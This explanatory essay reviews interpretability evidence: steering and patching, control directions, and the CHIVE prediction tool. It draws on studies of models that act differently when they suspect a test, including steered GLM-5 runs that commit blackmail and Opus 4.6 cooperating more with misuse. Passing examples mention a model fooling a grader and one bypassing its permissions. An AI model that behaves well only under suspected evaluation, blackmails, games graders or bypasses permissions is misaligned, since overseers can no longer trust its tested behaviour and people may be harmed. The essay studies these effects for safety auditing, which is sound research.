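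Anthropic offers a second interpretation of the Opus 4.6 results: checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. Suppressing that check would make harmful requests harder to detect, but the model would still make the check in real use, so the rise in misconduct would not predict worse behaviour there. Asking the steered model whether each request is harmful could help separate the two interpretations. If it recognises the harm but still helps, poorer recognition can't explain the rise in misconduct.

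Some researchers have tried steering on models when they already know how the models respond to tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints, which label the kind of data a program expects, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering made the model act during evaluations as it does in ordinary use. The method can therefore uncover behaviour that depends on a model's awareness of being tested, at least when training has deliberately created that dependence.

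*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model in its standing instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset, and worked better than steering. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. For the same reason, a steering direction made by contrasting "test" with "deployment" may not capture the belief that no test is taking place.

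### Bookshelves and blackmail

In 2026, the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, an open-weight model. The team used a scenario in which the model could commit blackmail. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post, reports that some control directions changed the blackmail rate about as much as the directions for test awareness did.

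One control came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led the model to commit blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, it often said that it was in an evaluation, and it did not commit blackmail. The team also monitored the model's performance on mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not badly damaged its general abilities, so such damage is unlikely to explain the results.

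Other results were hard to reconcile with a simple account of test awareness. Stronger steering did not always have a larger effect, and the effect could reverse. A single direction could make the model mention tests less often and also misbehave less often in the runs where it didn't mention them. Smith says the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real influence of test awareness, but wants more work before anyone relies on them for safety claims.

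The replication doesn't directly refute the results for Claude, because the models differ and Anthropic's controls had small effects in its own experiments. Behaviour is also easier to shift in either direction when a model misbehaves about half the time than when it almost never does. But the GLM-5 results show that steering with a direction for an unrelated subject can still change the behaviour. A direction computed from one pair of sentences contains every difference between them, including unintended associations, and the edit applies it in every layer.

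### Subtracting the control

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs. The rate rises to 50% when a tester subtracts the direction for test awareness, and to 45% when the tester instead subtracts an unrelated direction of the same strength, such as one for bookshelves. The first rise is therefore weak evidence that suspicion of a test was preventing misbehaviour in 30% of runs.

Effect of the targeted direction: 50 − 20 = 30 points

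Effect of the control direction: 45 − 20 = 25 points

Effect specific to the explanation: 30 − 25 = 5 points

Even those 5 points may be due to chance. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 50% and 45% is about 14 points. The tester would need about 765 runs in each condition to reduce that margin to 5 points. The subtraction is also valid only if both edits cause the same amount of unrelated disruption.

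The tester should compare the targeted direction with the whole spread of individual control directions, because controls can differ greatly in their effects. A single control may be unrepresentative, and an average can be misleading. For example, if ten controls raise the rate from 20% to 40% and ten others lower it from 20% to 0%, their average is 20%, the same as without steering, even though each control changed the rate by 20 points.

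### Choosing the control directions

Random directions of the same length as the targeted one are a common but weak control. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/√5000, or 0.014, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A random direction is therefore nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model uses, so a targeted direction can easily have a larger effect.

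Luo and colleagues compared three kinds of control on Qwen3-14B, using a direction meant to stop the model from agreeing with users who are wrong. Because directions of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, Luo and colleagues adjusted them until they all changed the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The targeted direction shifted the model's preference for the intended answer by an average of 4.23 logits.

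| Control directions (320 of each) | Effect that 95% of controls fell below | Controls that beat the targeted direction | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the targeted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main patterns of variation in the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Same prompt pairs, with the order within each pair randomly reversed | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

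The third kind of control is built almost the same way as the targeted direction, except for which prompt in each pair is the positive one. It gave the closest results, but it has the opposite weakness. All four controls that beat the targeted direction had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they were nearly the same direction. A tester who treated them as irrelevant would subtract part of the effect under study. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting each control's similarity to the targeted direction alongside its effect.

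A rival concept can provide a more demanding control. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares the direction for one ethical framework, *t*, with the direction for a competing one, *c*:

specificity = *s*ₜ(**v**ₜ) − *s*ₜ(**v**_c)

where *s*ₜ(**v**) is how strongly the model's answers reflect framework *t* after steering with **v**. As an invented example, the score might be 0.50 with the framework's own direction, 0.49 with its rival's and 0.32 with a random one. The direction beats the random control by 0.18, but its specificity is only 0.01. Both directions have made the model talk more about ethics in general. As the paper's title indicates, its directions for rival frameworks turned out to be interchangeable. For test awareness, a suitable rival might be the suspicion that a user is lying, which could also make a model more careful.

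One direction can also combine several concepts. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts contrasting an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering towards the automated grader increased misaligned behaviour in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but not in one about blackmail. A reader commenting on the post reported a replication in which the direction raised the model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33, compared with 24 for a random control. A version meant to isolate who was doing the grading raised the score to 42, while one meant to isolate the grading criterion lowered it to 13. The original direction apparently combined two influences that had opposite effects.

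### From what can happen to what did happen

Successful steering shows that a representation can produce a behaviour, but not that it did so in the unedited run. The same is true of a patch that works through a dormant route.

In the simplest case, a behaviour's score is **w**·*h*, where **w** gives how strongly each activation in *h* promotes the behaviour. Adding *c***v** to *h* changes the score by *c*(**w**·**v**), whatever the activations were beforehand. In the unedited run, the direction **v** contributed (**v**·*h*)(**w**·**v**) to the score. If **w**·**v** is 2 and *c* is 5, steering raises the score by 10, even if **v**·*h* was 0 in the unedited run and the direction contributed nothing there.

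Projecting the direction out tests this, because it removes only what the run contained. In the example, it would leave the score unchanged. If the behaviour disappears instead, the representation was probably helping to produce it, provided that a control of the same size doesn't have the same effect. A behaviour that survives removal is less informative, since other components may have compensated. Zero may also be an unusual value. If **v**·*h* is normally about 3, the tester can set it to that average, *m*, instead:

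*h*′ = *h* − (**v**·*h* − *m*)**v**

Anthropic's experiments are closer to removal than to addition, because their aim was to take away the model's existing suspicion that it was being tested. But they subtracted a fixed amount, which might have pushed some activations past the absence of suspicion and into a conviction that the situation was real. A change in behaviour would then reflect both that conviction and the loss of the suspicion.

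Varying the strength of the edit provides further evidence. If a representation drives a behaviour, larger increases in the representation should usually have larger effects, until the behaviour reaches a limit or the model breaks down. Reversing the direction should often reverse the effect, as it did for Luo and colleagues, whose average shift went from 4.23 to −3.90. A smooth curve doesn't prove that the direction is labelled correctly, because a mislabelled direction can produce one too. A curve that changes course, as some did for GLM-5, suggests that the edit is affecting more than one thing. Effects in only one direction also need explaining. For example, adding the maze agent's cheese vector may have done nothing because the network already represented the cheese fully.

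Side-effect checks measure what else the edit changed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that even steering a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model toward shorter answers made it more vulnerable to attacks designed to elicit harmful content. A similar side effect could explain why cooperation with misuse rose when Anthropic suppressed test awareness. The edit may have directly weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, rather than doing so by reducing its suspicion that it was being tested. The same paper altered its steering directions to reduce the damage to safety, and their intended effects stayed the same or grew stronger. Testers could try this with a direction for test awareness. If cooperation with misuse still rose after they removed the part that affects refusal, the explanation based on suspicion would be more convincing.

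### How reliable steering is

AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025 by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. A language model scored how well each answer expressed the concept and followed the original instruction, and how fluent it was. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Directions from average differences did well at the separate task of detecting whether a concept was present. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, because the tester may have found a poor direction.

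A direction that identifies a concept in a model's activations may not steer the model's behaviour as expected. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes that separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. The information was in the activations, but the models failed to use it or used it backwards. Laubrock also cites work by Torop and colleagues in which steering along a direction that identifies a concept promoted the opposite behaviour. A tester who assumed that the direction worked as labelled would misinterpret such a result.

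Average effects can hide failures on individual questions. In Luo and colleagues' main experiment, at least seven of the 128 questions moved 1.5 logits or more in the wrong direction, although the average shift was large and in the right direction. On a separate set of questions, the shift in preferences carried over only for Qwen, and no model they tested showed a reliable gain in accuracy. An explanation of one particular action therefore needs a test on that action.

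Steering may also become harder as models grow. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, reports that larger models had a narrower range of steering strengths that changed the answer without spoiling the output. The post suggests that steering against a clear, known fact may do more harm than steering against a vague inference, such as a model's guess that it is being evaluated. If so, a model that is certain it is being tested would be harder to steer than one that only suspects it.

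## How heatmap, patching and steering evidence compare

People cite heatmaps, patching results and steering results as evidence of why a model acted, but they support different claims. A heatmap is itself an explanation, and the randomisation check tests the method that produced it. Patching and steering test explanations already proposed.

| | Heatmap with a randomisation check | Activation patching | Steering |
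|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester changes | The model's weights, which become random numbers | Some activations, which the tester copies from a run that differs in one respect | Some activations, by adding or removing a chosen direction |
| What the tester measures | How much the heatmap changes | Whether the output changes as predicted | How often the behaviour occurs at several edit strengths |
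| Suitable control | Images on which trained and untrained networks should give different maps | The same activations from a run in which the factor under test stays the same | Directions for unrelated concepts that disturb the model equally |
| What a positive result supports | The method's maps depend on what the model learned | The copied activations can produce this output | The direction can influence this behaviour |
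| What a failure refutes | The method, as a source of evidence about such images | The claim that these activations carry the information, unless other components compensated | The claim that this representation influences the behaviour, unless the tester found a poor direction |

A failed check on a heatmap method discredits more than a failed patching test does. When guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' check on bone X-rays, all its heatmaps of those X-rays lost their value as evidence, including any that happened to highlight the right bone. If patching in a higher price fails to change a purchasing agent's choice of vendor, the result counts against price as the reason for that choice. It doesn't discredit patching, and price may still explain the agent's other choices.

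A tester can also judge a method by checking many of its explanations against interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness this way, with two conditions. Agreement means the method's importance scores predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance. Validity means training has prepared the model for the states those interventions produce.

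### Importance scores and the effects of edits

Heatmap methods can score pixels or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared feature scores with the effects of editing the features. They trained two classifiers, a linear probe and a small neural network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using features from the smallest GPT-2 model. They scored the features with integrated gradients, a version of gradient-times-input, and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

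For the small neural network, the three methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the edits' effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods significantly predicted the direction of those effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, because similar calculations can share the same error.

The low figures don't all reflect bad scoring. The scores explain a probe, which is a classifier that reads GPT-2's activations, while the edits change GPT-2's own output. SHAP is exact for a linear probe, yet its scores correlated with the size of the edits' effects at only 0.26. GPT-2 may use the features differently from the probe.

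The way Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores also made direction hard to predict. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

score = weight × (mean activation in the test sentences − mean activation in the reference sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same reviews, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely due to chance. For example, with a weight of 0.5, a mean of 2.1 and a reference mean of 2.0, the score is +0.05. If a different reference sample had a mean of 2.2, the score would be −0.05. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but among active features their correlation with the direction of the effect was still only 0.14 for the probe and 0.09 for the network.

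In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added or deleted emotional wording and checked whether the importance scores identified the features that changed. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one. AUROC was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the model had usually responded to them. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features. Importance scores may therefore miss reasons that involve an absence, such as a missing warning.

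### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers that patching identifies as carrying a fact are the best place to change it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored the original activations in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They also used an editing method called ROME to make the model state a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME changes the weights in one layer, whereas steering changes activations, but both test what a change in a chosen place can do.

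In layer 6, which ROME edits by default, edits worked slightly less well for facts that patching located there (correlation −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that edit success varied little. In every tested layer except the last, the edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average. But Hase and colleagues found a similarly weak link between patching results and edit success with other editing methods, other measures of success and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across the editing methods and goals, patching results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

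Hase and colleagues conclude that patching and editing measure different things. Patching shows where information about the fact is during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it, which may be possible at many layers. A common argument for patching results is that an edit in the located place worked. The disagreement weakens that argument, because an edit elsewhere might have worked too, but it doesn't refute the results themselves.

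### Swapping a whole state or adding an average direction

Patching usually copies activations from a single run, while steering often uses a direction averaged over many runs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) compared the two on questions whose text contradicts common sense, such as a statement that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes on the models' activations recovered the answer that the text supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang edited Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each of 42 questions that it had answered wrongly.

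| Edit to the activations | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Replace them with the same question's own activations | 0 of 42 |
| Add the average difference from matched questions that the model answered correctly | 8 of 42 (19.0%) |
| Replace them with those from a random question | 13 of 42 (31.0%) |
| Replace them with those from the matched question | 24 of 42 (57.1%) |

The average direction corrected a third as many answers as the full swap, and fewer than the random control. Ding and Zhang infer that averaging loses most of the useful information because that information is specific to each question. An average direction also pushes every answer the same way, for instance towards "yes", so it can't correct both a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no". Its failure is therefore weak evidence against an explanation of any one answer.

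The full swap has a problem too, because Ding and Zhang made it in the model's last layer, where copying the activations amounts to copying the other question's finished answer. The 57.1% may therefore mostly reflect how often that answer was also right for the new question.

Removing a direction and pushing along it also gave different results. Projecting out one direction removed 96.3% of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and for the same question with cause and effect reversed, while projecting out a random direction removed almost none. But pushing activations along the first direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The direction seems to help the model distinguish the two questions but doesn't seem to be enough to control its answer, although the experiment was too small to detect accuracy changes below about 10 points.

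In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked whether steering recreates the state a model normally enters. They gave models worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. Copying activations from an unshuffled prompt into one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying them into that layer and every later one. Steering produced 54% of the multi-layer copying effect in Qwen, using vectors 77 times as large as the natural difference between the shuffled and unshuffled runs, and 82% in Llama, using vectors 26 times as large. Steering vectors the same size as the natural difference had very little effect.

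The successful steering therefore did not work by recreating the model's normal activations in that layer. The failed swap doesn't show that those activations are unimportant, since later layers could still get information from the shuffled examples elsewhere in the prompt.

Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that did change the state the model worked from. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one, then altered the activations behind a written state without altering the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of similar complexity. When they changed the next move, the result usually changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards one answer.

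### Predicting the effects of edits with CHIVE

Some tools read activations without changing them, and their results can differ from those of steering. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 simple tasks on six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked even though applying the model's final step to its earlier layers rarely revealed the right answer. The reverse happened in only three. A more flexible probe found the answer in five of the 10, so the answer may be present in the activations even when one tool fails to find it.

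Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, examined whether such readings help to explain behaviour. They judged explanations by counterfactual simulatability, a standard from work by Chen and colleagues in 2023. By this standard, a good explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do when its input changes. Their system, CHIVE, produces suitable experiments in four steps:

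1. **Sample.** Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. **Investigate.** Have an investigator model run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.
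4. **Verify.** Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 read some code and wrote in 26 of 30 responses that randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the mistakes to 1 in 30. Removing the surrounding code to test a rival explanation did not reduce the error rate, which was about 93%.

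Another case resembles the stocking experiment. Asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B included *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its chain of thought, it cited the show's fame. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. A predictor model read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions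 about activations). The table gives AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3. Here, AUROC is the chance that the predictor rates a true claim above a false one.

| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
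| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools sometimes corrected a prediction, but they misled the predictor about as often. In one example, a model looking up goals on the streaming site Twitch copied the channel name "xqc" from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

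The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims, the natural language autoencoder gave an explicit causal statement for only three (0.6%). Access to this tool made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

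Karvonen and colleagues did not allow steering or patching, because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Their finding therefore counts against treating activation readings as evidence of causes, but it doesn't measure how useful steering or patching is.

### Whether the result applies to audits

Anthropic uses similar tools in its safety assessments. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their result may not carry over to those assessments. Anyone who can run the model can check CHIVE's claims directly, whereas auditors use these tools when they have no such check. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would make its activations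 easier to interpret. Auditors may also focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which could be more informative than average.

Auditors often describe what a model believed without saying what would have changed its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these descriptions often still imply a counterfactual. For example, a report that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this was illegitimate. Published assessments also rarely report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence".

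These tools have helped in earlier tests, where an auditor had to discover a hidden habit that researchers had trained into a model. Such habits often appear in the activations as ideas absent from the prompt, which makes them stand out. In CHIVE, the cause is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor can already see.

Some researchers value the tools mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, both models named the autoencoder's suggested cause within their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. For these behaviours, determining which hypothesis was correct was harder than suggesting hypotheses.

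### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. On new claims, both improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which was given only the transcript.

The training also helped with hints, which it had not targeted. In one test, a user gave an opinion on a moral dispute, and the model had to say whether its answer would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% where it hadn't. The larger model never said yes before training, and afterwards did so in only 11% of cases where the opinion had mattered.

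A model could make these predictions using inside knowledge or by learning how it tends to behave. To separate the two, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no evidence that the models used inside knowledge. An earlier study of hints with the same two models did find some evidence of this.

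Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker results. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, so they misled strong models. Researchers have continued to use CHIVE for training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes running it on 4,000 prompts with Qwen3.6-27B.

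### Testing explanations based on concepts

Some explanations name broad concepts that affect one another. If a job applicant had more education, for example, their work experience would probably differ too. To control such connections in the texts they created for *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote causal models for three tasks: screening CVs, identifying diseases from forum posts and predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses. GPT-4o turned each set of concept values into a text, using an invented persona and a template to make it more realistic. To create a counterfactual, they changed one concept, recalculated everything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

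The effect of the change on a model is

effect = *f*(new text) − *f*(original text)

where *f* gives the model's probability for each possible answer. Toker and colleagues compare explanations with this effect in two ways. Error distance measures how far an explanation's estimate is from the effect, with 0 being perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often the explanation ranks two changes correctly. Suppose a change in education raises the probability of an "outstanding" rating by 0.30, and a change in age raises it by 0.05. An explanation that scores them 0.9 and 0.2 gets both numbers wrong but the order right. Random ordering would be right about half the time.

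Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. The most successful method was to find an existing text that is similar to the original but has the changed concept, then compare the model's answers to the two. Its average error distance was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness was 0.74. Having a language model rewrite the original text scored 0.55 and 0.49 on the same measures. Erasing the concept from the model's activations, which they tried only on the disease task, scored 0.65 and 0.46.

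For three examples, Toker and colleagues listed the three concepts that mattered most. The best method found all three concepts in one example and missed one in each of the others. When GPT-4o rated CVs, the method missed race.

Rewriting a text and erasing a concept are also interventions, so they may score low partly because they test something different from the reference counterfactual. Erasing a symptom from the activations leaves the text unchanged, while the reference counterfactual changes the symptom in the text and everything else there that depends on it. An explanation such as "the model rejected her because of her education" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether her work experience would change too. The best method also searched texts from the same generator that produced the counterfactuals, an advantage it might not have with real CVs.

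The counterfactuals also show how strongly each model responds to demographic details. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 generally responded less than the three models trained on the generated texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that alignment training may be the reason, but these two models also had no chance to learn the associations built into the texts. Changing a nurse's race was an exception, affecting GPT-4o's predictions of violence more than any other model's.
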